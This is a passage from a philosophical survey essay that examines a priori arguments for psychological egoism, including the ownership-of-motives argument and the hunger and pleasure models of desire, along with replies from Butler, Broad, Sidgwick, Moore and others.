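# Can Psychological Egoism Be Proved A Priori? The Conceptual Arguments and Their Critics

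## What psychological egoism claims, and what an a priori proof would have to show

Psychological egoism (egoism for short) is the thesis that all of a person's ultimate desires are for her own good. Egoists grant that people give to strangers and sometimes die for their friends, but hold that people do these things ultimately for their own benefit. Philosophers most often attribute the view to Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham, though Joshua May observes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* entry that neither man argued much for it. Bentham's version is psychological hedonism, on which the only ultimate desires are for one's own pleasure and freedom from pain. Most philosophers reject egoism, largely because of objections that Joseph Butler published in 1726. Among social scientists, however, egoism was arguably the dominant view of human motivation for much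 of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* entry. Tilley (2023), in *On Deducing Ethical Egoism from Psychological Egoism*, thinks that it is regaining respect in some parts of academia.

Psychological egoism describes human motives, whereas ethical egoism, as Robert Shaver defines it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Egoism* (2002), is the view that a person morally ought to do whatever best serves her own interest. Rational egoism is the view that she rationally ought to do so, whether or not morality is involved.

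### Ultimate and instrumental desires

In May's example, Pam saves Jim from a burning office building at some risk to her own life. Suppose that Pam wants Jim to be safe and believes he will die unless somebody leads him down the back stairs. Together, these produce a new desire to reach the back stairs. That desire and a belief about a locked door produce another desire, to break the lock. These two new desires are instrumental, meaning that Pam has them because she believes fulfilling them will lead to something else she desires. A desire is ultimate if she wants its object (the state of affairs the desire is for) for its own sake. Some desires must be ultimate, because otherwise the chain of means would go on forever or loop back on itself.

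Egoists and their critics can agree about the lock and the stairs, and even that Pam wants Jim to be safe. They disagree about why she wants this. Critics say she may want his safety for its own sake, while egoists say she always has a further, self-interested reason, such as expecting to feel like a hero or dreading what people would think of her if she left him.

An egoist can accept that Pam sincerely reports having thought only of Jim, because she may be mistaken about her own motives. Tilley (2025) adds in *Psychological Egoism and Ought-Implies-Can* that her belief in a benefit to herself need not be rational, explicit or present to her mind at the time. The egoist needs to claim only that she believed the act would benefit her in some way, not that she considered it best for herself overall. Tilley calls the stronger reading a straw man. An egoist can admit that people often reach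 for an immediate or alluring benefit without asking whether something else would serve them better.

Whether a desire is egoistic depends partly on how the agent conceives of the person she wants to help. May retells a case in which John sees a man with his hair on fire and wants to help him, without realising he is looking into a mirror. If John's desire is ultimate, it is a desire for the good of another person, although John himself will benefit.

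Philosophers disagree about what a person's good consists in. Shaver sorts the theories into those that identify it with satisfying her desires (often only her desires about herself), those that identify it with things such as knowledge or virtue that are valuable whether or not she wants them, and mixtures of the two. Hedonists identify it with pleasure. An egoist can adopt any of these theories, but some of the a priori arguments depend on a particular one.

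Many writers put the thesis in terms of selfishness, including Feinberg (1978), in the much-reprinted teaching essay *Psychological Egoism*, and Holton (2009), in the MIT lecture notes *Egoism*. May prefers "self-interested", with good reason. If Pam goes home after the fire and takes a well-earned nap that inconveniences no one, she acts for her own benefit, but nobody would call her selfish. To call someone selfish is to blame them for how they treat others. Holton tries defining egoistic desires as those that involve too little attention to other people's needs, but notes that by this definition Robinson Crusoe could not have been an egoist.

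### Three strengths of the thesis

Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry, separates three claims that egoists might make.

- No one ever acts for another person's sake. Pam cares about Jim's safety only as a means to something for herself.
- No one ever acts for another person's sake alone. Pam may care about Jim for himself, but some desire for her own good is always at work alongside.
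- No one acts for another person's sake when she expects to be worse off for it. Pam may care about Jim for himself, and may go into the building for that reason, provided she does not expect to lose by it.

Pure altruism and self-sacrifice can each occur without the other, so the two weaker claims need separate statements. Kraut imagines a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and rings the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. He acts purely for another's benefit but sacrifices nothing. Conversely, if Pam wanted both Jim's safety and a hero's welcome, and expected her burns to outweigh the welcome, her motives would be mixed but she would still be making a sacrifice.

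Philosophers who discuss psychological egoism usually mean the strongest claim, that no one ever acts for another's sake. A proof of it would also prove the weaker claims that no one acts purely for another's sake and that no one does so at a loss to themselves. Proving the weaker claims would not prove the strongest one, and Kraut finds no good a priori argument for either weaker claim on its own.

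Because the claim is this strong, a single ultimate desire for anything other than the agent's own good would refute it, and the desire does not have to be a kind one. Butler pointed to revenge, since a man may want his enemy harmed without expecting to be any better off. Other people want great works of art to survive, or want to do their duty or obey God. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a madman who wants chimpanzees to have a tea party in a cathedral. May suggests that the madman might even provide for the party in his will, so that enjoying the spectacle could not be his purpose.

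Cases like these show that egoism and altruism can both be false. Altruism, as a thesis about motives, is the claim that some ultimate desires are for the good of others. Suppose Pam is the fire warden for her floor and goes back in only because she thinks it her duty, with no concern for Jim's welfare or her own. Egoism is then false, because Pam has an ultimate desire to do her duty. But her case is no evidence for altruism, and if everyone were like her in this respect, altruism would be false as well. An egoist who proved altruism impossible would therefore still have to rule out ultimate desires like those in the cases of duty, spite and the tea party.

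### The logical terms

A statement is a priori if someone can know it by reasoning about concepts, without evidence from observation or experiment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* entry contrasts knowing that all bachelors are unmarried, which requires no such evidence, with knowing that it is raining, which requires looking outside.

A tautology is a statement that is true by the meaning of its words. Hauptli (2013), in *Hauptli's Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"*, gives the example "All dogs are dogs". The sentence is true whatever dogs do, so nobody learns anything about dogs from it. Tautologies are a priori, but many philosophers think that other a priori statements are more informative. One example is that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once. A person can apparently see this by thinking about it, although the definition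 of "red" doesn't mention green. Critics sometimes complain that egoism would be trivial if it were a priori. Holton replies that it would be trivial at most if it were true by definition, so the egoist may reasonably hope for a proof that is both a priori and informative.

Two faults can make such a proof fail even though it looks sound. One is equivocation, the use of one word or phrase in two senses within an argument. Hans Hansen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry, gives a stock example: death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, and so death is happiness. "End" means ceasing in the first premise and purpose in the second, so nothing connects the premises.

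The other fault is begging the question, which means relying on a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would accept. Suppose two people disagree about whether the death penalty is wrong, and one argues that it must be, because it is murder. Both agree that murder is wrong, but they disagree about whether an execution is murder or justified killing, so the argument cannot persuade the other person. An argument that begs the question may still be valid, as Hansen explains, whereas the conclusion of an equivocating argument does not follow from its premises.

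### What a proof would gain, and what it must deliver

Experience gives psychological egoism only weak support. If an egoist says that everyone she knows is self-interested, Kraut points out, someone else can reply that he knows plenty of people who are not. Feinberg complains that egoists seldom offer the controlled experiments and surveys that a theory about everyone's motives would need, and rely mostly on armchair arguments. Experiments on helping have since supplied a good deal of evidence, but no number of observed cases could by itself establish a claim about every action anyone has ever performed.

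A proof from concepts would be a different kind of support. In *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, Moran (2025) distinguishes the empirical claim that people always act from self-interest from what he calls Conceptual Egoism, the claim that an action with any other motive is inconceivable. Evidence about behaviour bears on the empirical claim, but only reflection on what it is to have a motive or an aim could support the conceptual one. The distinction is easy to miss because egoists of both kinds use the word "cannot". The egoist whom Feinberg describes believes that people are incapable of ultimately wanting anything but their own interest, but he attributes this incapacity to psychological laws, which can be discovered only through evidence.

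If the conceptual proof worked, it would give us roughly the kind of certainty about psychological egoism that we have about simple arithmetic. Psychological egoism would hold for every agent, including the dead and people no psychologist has studied. It would also be immune to counterexample. We can tell without looking that someone who reports finding a cube with seven sides has miscounted. In the same way, we could tell that someone who reports that Pam acted for Jim's sake has misdescribed the rescue, whatever its details.

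The certainty of an a priori proof has limits, because the egoist who gives it may have made a mistake. Someone who carefully adds a column of figures in her head has an a priori reason to trust the total, but she can still discover with a calculator that she got it wrong. Similarly, a convincing case of someone acting for another's sake could not refute a sound proof, but it might be a good reason to recheck the steps.

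Immunity to counterexample is also easy to achieve, since every tautology has it. Feinberg, as Hauptli summarises him, holds that a person understands an empirical hypothesis only if she knows what would count as evidence against it. Shaver likewise thinks that defenders of egoism intend a theory that observation could at least in principle refute. An egoist with an a priori proof could reject the demand for possible counterevidence, because nobody makes that demand of arithmetic. But she must still meet a weaker demand, that her conclusion exclude something a person would have thought possible before hearing the proof. The obvious candidate is Pam's wanting Jim to live for his own sake.

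Moran makes the point by considering a version of egoism that rules out no motive. If egoism says only that everyone aims at getting whatever she aims at, then she can desire anything, including another person's good or harm. Suppose the egoist accepts that Pam wanted exactly what her admirers think she wanted, and merely redescribes this as Pam's pursuit of her own satisfaction. Then the egoist and the admirers agree about Pam's motives and disagree only about how to describe them.

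### The common form of the arguments

Most of the a priori arguments for egoism fit one pattern:

(1) A desire of the agent's own motivates every intentional action.

(2) Every such desire aims at the agent's own satisfaction or good.

(3) So every intentional action aims at the agent's own satisfaction or good.

In Pam's case, some desire led her into the building. Since all her desires aim at her own satisfaction or good, her going in did too. The reasoning is a priori because it uses no fact about Pam except that she acted. The conclusion follows if the words keep the same meaning throughout. Whether it amounts to the strongest form of egoism depends on what "aims" means. If a desire could aim both at Pam's good and at Jim's good for its own sake, the conclusion would allow that she acted partly for Jim's sake. The egoist needs (2) to mean that the agent ultimately seeks only her own good.

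Some philosophers doubt (1) because they think a sense of duty can move a person who has no desire to act. But (1) is plausible if "desire" covers whatever concern leads someone to act, and an opponent of egoism can accept it on that reading without giving up their position. Pam's desire for Jim's safety is still her own desire. The simplest a priori argument that Holton considers shows that (1) does little to support egoism by itself. Its only premise is that everything I do is motivated by my desire to do it, and its conclusion is that all my motives are selfish. Holton points out that the egoist has to add that acting on one's own desires is acting selfishly, and an opponent will want an argument for that.

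So the a priori arguments differ mainly in how they support (2). Some egoists appeal to the bare fact that the desire belongs to the agent. Others take hunger as the model for all desire and conclude that all anyone really wants is to feel satisfied. Other arguments rely on definitions, either of a person's good as whatever she seeks or of her self-interest as whatever she prefers. Another argument is that nobody can make sense of an action without finding some benefit in it for the agent.

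## The argument that every motive belongs to the agent

If Pam goes into a burning building, she must be acting on a motive of her own, because she cannot act on anyone else's. Some people conclude that she must be acting for herself. This is the simplest a priori argument for egoism, since it requires only that a person's motives are her own, with no theory of pleasure or of what makes a life go well.

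Most philosophers who have stated the argument did so to reject it. Butler gave an early version in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy*, his targets were the "selfish" theories associated with Hobbes and Bernard Mandeville. In Sermon XI he considers the argument that every affection, even love of one's neighbour, is a kind of self-love, because it belongs to the man who has it and the pleasure of gratifying it is his.

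Feinberg quotes a fuller version from a 1952 book on Butler by Austin Duncan-Jones, who goes on to reject it. In outline:

(a) Every action of mine comes from motives that are mine and nobody else's.

(b) So whenever I act, I am pursuing my own ends.

(c) So whenever I act, I am pursuing something for myself.

(d) So I always act selfishly, and since the same is true of everyone, so does everyone else.

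Alasdair MacIntyre (1967), in *Egoism and Altruism*, an article for the Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the argument as a challenge to anyone who doubts Hobbes's assumption that people are self-seeking. The egoist asks how anything could give me a motive unless it seemed that it would satisfy a desire of mine. If nothing could, the egoist continues, then satisfying my desires is the goal of everything I do, and a person who seeks only to satisfy his own desires is surely self-seeking. The argument is strongest in this form because the critic has to produce a counterexample. It seems that she must either describe an action that serves no desire of the agent's, which looks like an action without a motive, or concede.

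### Where "my end" changes its meaning

Step (a) is hard to deny. Even if Pam goes in only because Jim's mother begs her to, she is moved by her own desire to do as the mother asks. Taken alone, (a) is close to what the philosopher Martin Hollis calls philosophical egoism, the thesis that an agent is moved only by her own desires, whatever those desires are for.

In (b), "my own ends" can mean either the ends I have or ends that concern me. The phrase "my photographs" is similarly ambiguous. If a photographer truthfully says that all the photographs on the wall are hers, it doesn't follow that they are all pictures of her. In the first sense of "my own ends", (b) follows from (a) and is true of Pam, whose end is Jim's safety. But (c) follows only if the phrase has the second sense, and nothing in (a) shows that Pam's ends concern Pam. The words "for myself" make the change of sense easy to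 overlook, since a person who does something for herself may be doing it on her own initiative or for her own benefit.

MacIntyre's version has another weakness. Suppose an object can give me a motive only if it answers to a desire of mine. This is a condition of my having the motive, but the egoist treats it as the goal of my action. Conditions and goals often differ. In many countries, for example, people must register before they can vote, but having registered is not their goal in voting.

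The move from (c) to (d) is also open to doubt, because an end that concerns me need not be my own good. *Some Reflections on Hobbes, Butler, and Egoism*, a UMass Boston course handout, uses the example of reputation. Someone may crave a particular person's esteem and yet decide, on reflection, that having it would not be in her interest. A more extreme case is a penitent who wants to suffer for what he has done. His end concerns only himself, but it is not obviously for his own good.

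MacIntyre himself rejects the argument, and he doubts that we can always sort ends into mine and other people's. If I want a life of friendship and trust, he says, wanting my friends' good and wanting my own are not two separate desires. The good I seek in such a life is mine only in that I see its worth and seek it. An egoist might answer that I want the friendship for what I get out of it, but the fact that the desire is mine does not support this claim about what I value in friendship.

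### Butler's reply

Butler granted that a man's love for his neighbour is his own and that he takes pleasure in gratifying it. But he replied that if these facts make the affection self-love, then "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love". An egoist might welcome that result, but Butler took it as a sign that the word had changed its meaning, since "this is not the language of mankind". People use "self-love" to distinguish some motives from others, which they could not do if it covered every motive.

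An appeal to ordinary usage settles little by itself, because theorists sometimes have good reasons to depart from it. Butler recognised this, and argued that even if people did talk in the egoist's way, we would need other words to distinguish a man who acts because he has coolly considered his own advantage from one who, out of revenge or friendship, knowingly ruins himself to harm or help someone. The two have in common only that each acts on an inclination of his own. If we called the first motive "calculating self-love" and the second "friendly self-love", the egoist would still have to show that the second was a disguised form of the first.

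This reply relies on Butler's distinction between self-love and what he calls particular passions. Self-love is a general desire for one's own happiness, and only creatures that can reflect on their own interest have it. Adams (1997) takes Butler to mean a person's overall good in the long run. The particular passions include hunger, ambition, revenge and love of one's neighbour. Someone acting from self-love wants external things only as means to happiness, whereas someone acting from a particular passion wants the thing itself, whether or not it would be good for him on the whole. Butler calls actions from self-love "interested" and names the others after the passion they come from, as friendly, ambitious or revengeful.

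These motives often conflict. Broad (1930), in *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, observes that people in the grip of rage or parental affection do things they know at the time to be imprudent. He also agrees with Butler that the world contains far too little self-love. In his view, pride, envy and anger continually overcome people's concern for their own happiness, which leaves them and those around them worse off.

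This does not refute egoism, because Butler's self-love is a desire for one's long-term happiness, and egoists also count desires for immediate benefit as self-interested. An egoist can grant that the vengeful man is not acting from cool self-love and say that he sacrifices his future for the relief of hitting back. But that is a claim about what he wants. On the ownership argument, his revenge would count as self-love whatever he wanted, even if he wanted only his enemy's pain.

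Butler adds that the argument gives no reason to think benevolence in particular is fake. Hatred, ambition and love of the arts also belong to the people who have them, so all these motives are equally interested or equally disinterested. He does not much mind which word we use, since "every one is at liberty to use words as he pleases". A cynic who uses this argument to call Pam's concern for Jim self-interested has renamed the concern without showing that another motive lies beneath it.

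### Broad on ownership and object

The mistake, Broad writes, is that "we confuse the ownership of an impulse with its object." Sympathy and malice both belong to the person who feels them, but neither has that person's happiness as its object. The object of sympathy is another person's happiness, and that of malice is another person's misery. Broad also identifies a confusion about the word "satisfaction", but it supports a different argument.

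Broad also corrects Butler, who had written as if the object of hunger were simply food. A butcher on his way to market is after food too, Broad points out, though he may not be hungry. The butcher wants to buy food cheaply and sell it at a high price, while the hungry man wants to eat it. Strictly, the object of an impulse is always to change or preserve some state of a thing or person, never the thing or person itself. This matters for egoism because we cannot tell whether a desire is for the agent's own good until we say who is to be in what state.

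Broad then distinguishes the object of an impulse from its cause, its side effects and the pleasure of satisfying it. He compares hunger with pity:

| | Hunger | Pity |
|---|---|---|
| Whose impulse it is | The hungry person's | The pitying person's |
| What sets it off | Her own lack of food | Someone else's distress |
| What it is for | That she eat | That the other person's distress end |
| Typical side effects | Tastes, pleasant or unpleasant | Gratitude in the sufferer |
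| Who feels pleasure when it is satisfied | She does | She does |

The first and last rows refer to the agent in both columns, and they would do so for any impulse. Duncan-Jones's version of the argument starts from the first row, and Butler's also uses the last. But egoism is a claim about the third row, where hunger and pity differ.

An egoist can make a claim about the third row directly, as Hobbes did when he defined pity as fear for oneself at the sight of another's distress. Butler attacked this definition in a footnote that Broad admired as a model of philosophical reasoning. If pity were fear for oneself, the most sympathetic people would be the most cowardly, and admiring their sympathy would mean admiring their timidity. We also pity a friend in trouble more than a stranger, but it is doubtful that a friend's trouble makes us more afraid for ourselves than a stranger's does.

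These objections show that pity is not fear, but they do not rule out other self-regarding accounts of it. In a story that MacIntyre repeats from John Aubrey's *Brief Lives*, a clergyman saw Hobbes give alms to a beggar and asked whether he would have done so if Jesus had not commanded it. Hobbes answered that the gift relieved the beggar's distress and also his own distress at seeing it. If Hobbes gave only to relieve his own distress, he acted egoistically. But that is a hypothesis about one man's purpose. He could equally have meant to relieve the beggar, and the desire to give would have been his in either case.

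### Feinberg's tautology objection

Feinberg holds that a tautology cannot entail a factual statement, and he thinks the argument breaks this rule of logic. The egoist begins with the statement that every voluntary action comes from a motive of the agent's own, which Feinberg regards as a tautology. But the egoist must prove that every voluntary action comes from a selfish motive, and that is a factual statement. The argument also counts an action as unselfish only if it has no motive at all. If "unselfish" means that, we learn nothing about human character from the claim that nobody acts unselfishly.

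A tautology cannot entail any statement that could have been false. One statement entails another when there is no possible situation in which the first is true and the second false. A tautology is true in every possible situation, so anything it entails must be too. For example, "All bachelors are unmarried" does not entail that it is raining, because it is also true when it is not raining.

But an egoist who offers an a priori proof thinks her conclusion is necessary, in the way that nothing can be red and green all over at once. Feinberg therefore cannot use the rule against her without first showing that unselfish motives are possible, which she denies. Nor can he rely on her conclusion seeming much more informative than her premise, since mathematicians regularly derive surprising results from premises that look trivial.

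A simpler objection does not need the rule. We can grant that every voluntary action comes from a motive of the agent's own and still try to describe a case in which the motive is not selfish. Pam goes into the building because she wants Jim to live. The desire is hers, but she wants this for his sake. If this description contains a contradiction, it does not arise because the desire is hers, since that fact concerns only who has the desire. The egoist may have another reason for thinking the case impossible, but that would be a different argument.

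This objection also works if the first statement is not a tautology. Even if we had discovered that human beings act only on their own desires, we would still have to find out what those desires were for.

### What an egoist could add

The egoist's most direct way to make the argument valid is to add the premise that all of a person's ultimate desires are for her own good. If Pam's desire for Jim's safety is her own, it then follows that she wants his safety either as a means to her own good or as part of it. But the added premise is psychological egoism itself, and nobody who believed that Pam wanted Jim to live for his own sake would grant it.

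Moran also accuses the egoist of begging the question, using the case of someone who helps a stranger across the street. The egoist says that the helper got what he wanted, that this was why he did it, and that he was therefore satisfying his own aims. Moran accepts all of this and rejects only the further conclusion that the aim was egoistic, because whether a person can aim at a stranger's safety is the point in dispute.

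An argument does not beg the question merely because its premises are strong enough to yield its conclusion, since that is true of every valid argument. This one begs the question because the egoist has offered no support for the premise apart from the conclusion. If she defended the premise with a theory of what desire is, she would no longer be begging the question, but the argument would then depend on that theory, and the fact that every motive belongs to the agent would add almost nothing.

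She could instead stipulate that "for her own good" only means "from a desire of her own". That also makes the argument valid, but it reduces the conclusion to something Pam's admirers already accept.

A more promising addition is the theory that a person's good consists in the satisfaction of her desires. If every desire counts, Jim's survival is good for Pam simply because she wants it. May, in his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thinks that the ownership argument relies on a view of this kind, which he calls obviously false. Yet even if the view were true, it would show only that Pam benefits by succeeding, not that she went in for the sake of the benefit. Besides, as Shaver notes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism, the theory is most plausible if it counts only self-regarding desires. That version does not help the egoist, who would have to show that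 Pam's desire was self-regarding before claiming that fulfilling it was good for Pam.

MacIntyre traces the confusion to the belief that philosophers can characterise human motives purely a priori, by reflecting on desire, passion, pleasure and pain. He thinks only observation can reveal how varied people's aims are. He may be right, but the failure of this argument does not prove it, because an argument that began from a richer account of desire or action would need a separate reply.

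### The subject and the object of a desire

Moran says the egoist confuses the subject of a desire, meaning the person who has it, with its object, meaning what that person wants. In his words, the egoist "silently inserts the Subject of desire into the description of the Object". For example, when Pam wants Jim to be safe, the egoist redescribes this as Pam's wanting one of her own desires to come true. This makes Pam part of what she wants, when she was originally only the person wanting it.

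Moran thinks people make this mistake because they look at an agent from outside and then attribute the outside view to her. He borrows an example from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who imagines wanting to learn to play the clarinet. If Boyle gets his wish, he will be the one who learns, but he need not care that he in particular becomes a clarinet player. That would be a different and more self-absorbed wish. Another example, from Kristina Musholt, is a squirrel that jumps to a neighbouring branch to get some walnuts. An observer explaining the jump will mention where the squirrel is sitting, but the squirrel needs to perceive only the tree and the nuts.

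So a desire need not include a thought about oneself, even when only one's own action could fulfil it. An egoist might reply that the thought is there but unconscious. Perhaps it sometimes is, but the reply is a psychological hypothesis, and she cannot support it merely by pointing out that the desire belongs to the agent.

Moran finds a related point in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, that a perfect altruist can get what he wants only if somebody else has independent desires. Suppose Jim, once rescued, wants to do something for Pam in return and asks her what she would like. If she replies only that she wants her life to go as well as possible, he still does not know what to do. Rawls calls benevolence "second-order" because it depends on other desires. Moran argues that self-love is second-order too, at least if happiness consists in getting what one wants. He uses this to rebuild Butler's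 further argument that self-love could not be a person's only motive.

Benevolence also shows how the ownership argument arises from viewing an agent's motives from the outside. A friend who wants Pam's life to go well may hope that Jim is rescued because his survival matters so much to Pam and would make her life better. Pam herself may want Jim to survive for a reason that has nothing to do with improving her life. The egoist attributes the friend's reason to Pam.

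In *What We Owe to Each Other*, T. M. Scanlon distinguishes two senses of "the good for" a person that fit this case. In the broad sense, the good for Pam includes everything she has reason to aim at and value. In the narrow sense, it includes things only insofar as they make her life better. Scanlon warns that concentrating on well-being makes all of a person's aims look self-interested. Jim's survival can be part of the good for Pam in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. Even if it does make her life better, she may value it for another reason.

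Rawls's remark comes from a criticism of utilitarianism, and Scanlon was discussing the place of well-being in moral thought; neither was writing about psychological egoism. The parallels help explain why the ownership argument is tempting, but they are not evidence about anyone's motives. According to Moran, separating subject from object shows only that the egoist has not established her claim. The egoist could still be right that Pam went in for her own sake, but would need a reason that did not apply equally to every possible desire.

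## The argument that every desire seeks a feeling of satisfaction

To show that Pam went into the building for her own sake, an egoist needs a claim about what desires aim at, as well as whose desires they are. One such claim is that anyone who wants something ultimately wants the feeling of satisfaction she expects from getting it. If that is what desiring is, then Pam's desire for Jim's safety is ultimately a desire for her own feeling of satisfaction, and we can know this without further evidence about her.

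### Hunger as the model of desire

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism, Kraut builds the argument from ideas in Plato's *Meno* and *Symposium*. Its premises are that a desire always motivates us to act and that all desires are like hunger. According to the egoist, a hungry person wants to eat only as a means to the feeling of having had enough.

Suppose I give you a gift simply because I think you will like it. I acted, so a desire moved me, and it seems to have been a desire that you be pleased. But if this desire is like hunger, I want your pleasure as a hungry person wants food, only as a means to the satisfaction I will feel when I get it. The same reasoning applies to every action, so the strongest form of egoism follows.

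This argument includes an explicit premise about the object of every desire, so it doesn't infer the object from who has the desire. It would prove that altruism is impossible, and also that revenge, duty and the chimpanzees' tea party are all ways of obtaining a feeling, so the egoist would not have to deal with those cases separately. Her conclusion would be a form of psychological hedonism, since the feeling is either a pleasure or a relief from discomfort.

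One reason to take hunger as the model is that desire seems to involve a lack. In the *Symposium*, Socrates gets the poet Agathon to agree that people desire what they do not have, and an empty stomach is an obvious example. Yet a person can lack things other than feelings. While Jim is trapped, one thing Pam wants and lacks is his safety. She may also lack peace of mind, but the egoist has to show that she wants Jim out only for the sake of it.

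### Providing for children after one's death

Kraut's counterexample is a parent who wants her young children to be prosperous long after her death and takes steps that slightly improve their chances. She cannot be looking forward to the pleasure of seeing them prosper, because she knows she will be dead by then. Kraut thinks she also gets little satisfaction when she takes these steps, since she can only hope that they will succeed.

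According to Kraut, hunger seems different from a parent's desire for her children to flourish, because someone who still feels hungry after eating has not satisfied her hunger. A hungry person has to feel a certain way before she has what she wants, but the parent does not. If the parent dies contented and her children are later ruined, she has not got what she wanted. If she dies anxious and they flourish, she has got it.

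An egoist might reply that the parent wants peace of mind now. Many people do feel relieved once they have made a will, and even a little relief might explain an act as easy as signing a form. So it is not enough for Kraut to say that the parent gets little satisfaction. His case is stronger if the parent hands over resources she needs herself, but an egoist could still say that her worry was worse than the loss.

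A better answer is that the reply changes the kind of claim the egoist is making. She set out to show that every desire, by its nature, must be for a feeling. A critic can refute this by coherently describing a desire that is not for a feeling, whether or not anybody has it. We can easily imagine a parent who knows how often such arrangements fail, expects to worry just as much after signing, and signs anyway. The egoist may doubt that such parents exist, but that is a guess about their psychology, and she needs evidence for it.

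She could instead limit the hunger model to desires whose outcome the agent expects to witness. Pam expects to see Jim safe, so the model would still cover her desire. But she would then be conceding that a person can want something without wanting a feeling from it. If the parent can want her children's prosperity this way, the egoist needs a new reason to think Pam cannot want Jim's safety the same way.

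### Whether hunger itself fits the model

In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick denies that even hunger is a desire for a feeling. As far as he can observe, it is a direct impulse to eat. Eating is usually pleasant, and hungry people often look forward to the pleasure, but he finds by introspection that hunger can occur without this anticipation. The desire to eat and the desire for the pleasure of eating can also lead to different behaviour. A gourmand, who cares a great deal about the pleasure, may make himself hungrier before a meal and then hold back during it so that the enjoyment lasts.

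Some writers described hunger instead as a wish to escape a present discomfort. Sidgwick thinks this is also a mistake. Someone trying to escape a pain wants only to be in some other state, whereas someone who wants to eat wants a particular result. Sidgwick grants that a frustrated desire is usually painful, and that the person who has it then also wants to be rid of the pain. But she can satisfy this second desire by suppressing the first. A dieter who wants only to be rid of the discomfort can do so without eating, by taking a pill that kills her appetite, but someone looking forward to dinner would not want the pill, because she wants to eat.

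Kraut concedes more to the egoist than Sidgwick does, since he accepts that hunger is a desire for a certain state of consciousness. Broad agrees with Sidgwick that hunger is a desire to eat. Perhaps we use the word "hunger" both for wanting to eat and for wanting to stop feeling hungry. The argument fails either way, because if Sidgwick is right, hunger is itself a counterexample to the claim that all desires are for feelings, and if Kraut is right, we still have no reason to think the parent's desire is also for a feeling.

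### Mill on desire and pleasure

A hedonist can drop the comparison with hunger and identify desire with pleasure directly. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill tries to prove that happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. He thinks the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, so he has to show that they ultimately desire nothing but happiness. In chapter 4 he claims that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact", and that it is "a physical and metaphysical impossibility" to desire a thing more or less than we find the idea of it pleasant.

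Mill's claim that "desiring a thing" and "finding it pleasant" name the same psychological fact sounds like a claim about concepts, yet he presents it as a matter of fact that we can settle only by observing ourselves and others. Sidgwick objects that if the two expressions name one fact, it is a contradiction to deny that people desire what they find pleasant, and there is nothing to observe. This objection is a little hasty, because two expressions can name the same thing without our knowing it from their meanings. Astronomers had to discover that "the morning star" and "the evening star" name the same planet. Mill may have thought that careful introspection reveals a similar identity between desire and pleasure. If so, his claim is empirical and cannot give the egoist an a priori proof.

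Sidgwick traces the confusion to an ambiguity in the word "pleasure". When we say that a man does "as he pleases", we usually mean only that he chooses what he does, and he may not expect to enjoy it. If "pleasant" means whatever attracts the will, then it is a tautology that we desire what is pleasant. In this sense Pam found it pleasant to enter a burning building. But if pleasure is a kind of feeling, people can reasonably disagree about whether we always aim at it. Mill needs to show that we do, and he cannot do so by appealing to the tautology.

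G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), finds a different confusion in Mill. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher F. H. Bradley, he distinguishes a pleasant thought from the thought of a pleasure. Suppose I want a glass of port. The idea of drinking it pleases me now, and this pleasure helps to produce my desire. Moore is willing to grant that a present pleasure of this kind is among the causes of every desire. But I already have that pleasure, so it cannot be what I want. I want whatever the pleasant thought is about, in this case drinking the port. A pleasure is the object of my desire only if I am thinking of the enjoyment I expect from the drink.

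Being attracted by the idea of something and expecting to enjoy it are easy to confuse because the same words describe both. If someone asks why I want a glass of port, I can answer "because there is pleasure in it", meaning either that the idea attracts me or that I expect to enjoy the drink. Moore points out that Mill himself moves between saying that the idea of a thing is pleasant and saying that we think of the thing as pleasant, as though these were the same.

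Moore's distinction also helps explain the parent's case. It may please her to think of her children prospering as adults, and without that pleasure she might never make a will. But the thought pleases her before she has done anything for them. If she wanted only to enjoy the thought, she could daydream about their success without leaving them any money.

Moore also has a less convincing argument. If I wanted nothing but pleasure, he says, my desire could not direct me to wine rather than to wormwood, a bitter herb, so the wine must be part of what I want. A hedonist can answer that my belief about which drink I will enjoy directs me to the wine. On this view, I want the wine only as a means to pleasure, just as Pam wants to reach the back stairs only as a means to getting Jim out.

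Mill admits that people want some things other than pleasure for their own sakes, such as virtue and money. He tries to reconcile this with hedonism by saying that they want these things as parts of their happiness. Moore replies that coins cannot be part of anyone's pleasant feelings. Likewise, if happiness consists of feelings, Pam's happiness could include her awareness that Jim is safe, but not his safety itself. Mill could use "happiness" broadly enough to include Jim's safety. But then Pam's desire for her own happiness could include an ultimate desire for Jim's good, and Mill would have given up hedonism.

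### John Clarke's argument from uneasiness

Philosophers often warn students not to confuse expecting pleasure from getting what one wants with wanting it for the sake of the pleasure. They seldom name an egoist who has made this mistake. Tilley (2015), in *John Clarke of Hull's Argument for Psychological Egoism*, finds one in John Clarke, the master of a grammar school in Hull. Clarke published his argument in *The Foundation of Morality in Theory and Practice* in 1726, the same year as Butler's sermons. In Tilley's simplified version, it runs:

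(1) If we desire something, we are uneasy about the lack of it.

(2) If we are uneasy about the lack of something, we regard it as a source of pleasure.

(3) So if we desire something, we regard it as a source of pleasure.

Clarke takes (1) from John Locke's theory that desire is simply uneasiness at the absence of something. Step (2) is plausible if "pleasure" includes relief from any discomfort, however slight. Pam is uneasy while Jim is in the building, and she knows that this uneasiness will end when he is out. She therefore regards his rescue as a source of relief, and so of pleasure in this broad sense. Clarke thought that anyone who denied this would contradict himself by saying that the mind can be troubled by something that cannot trouble it.

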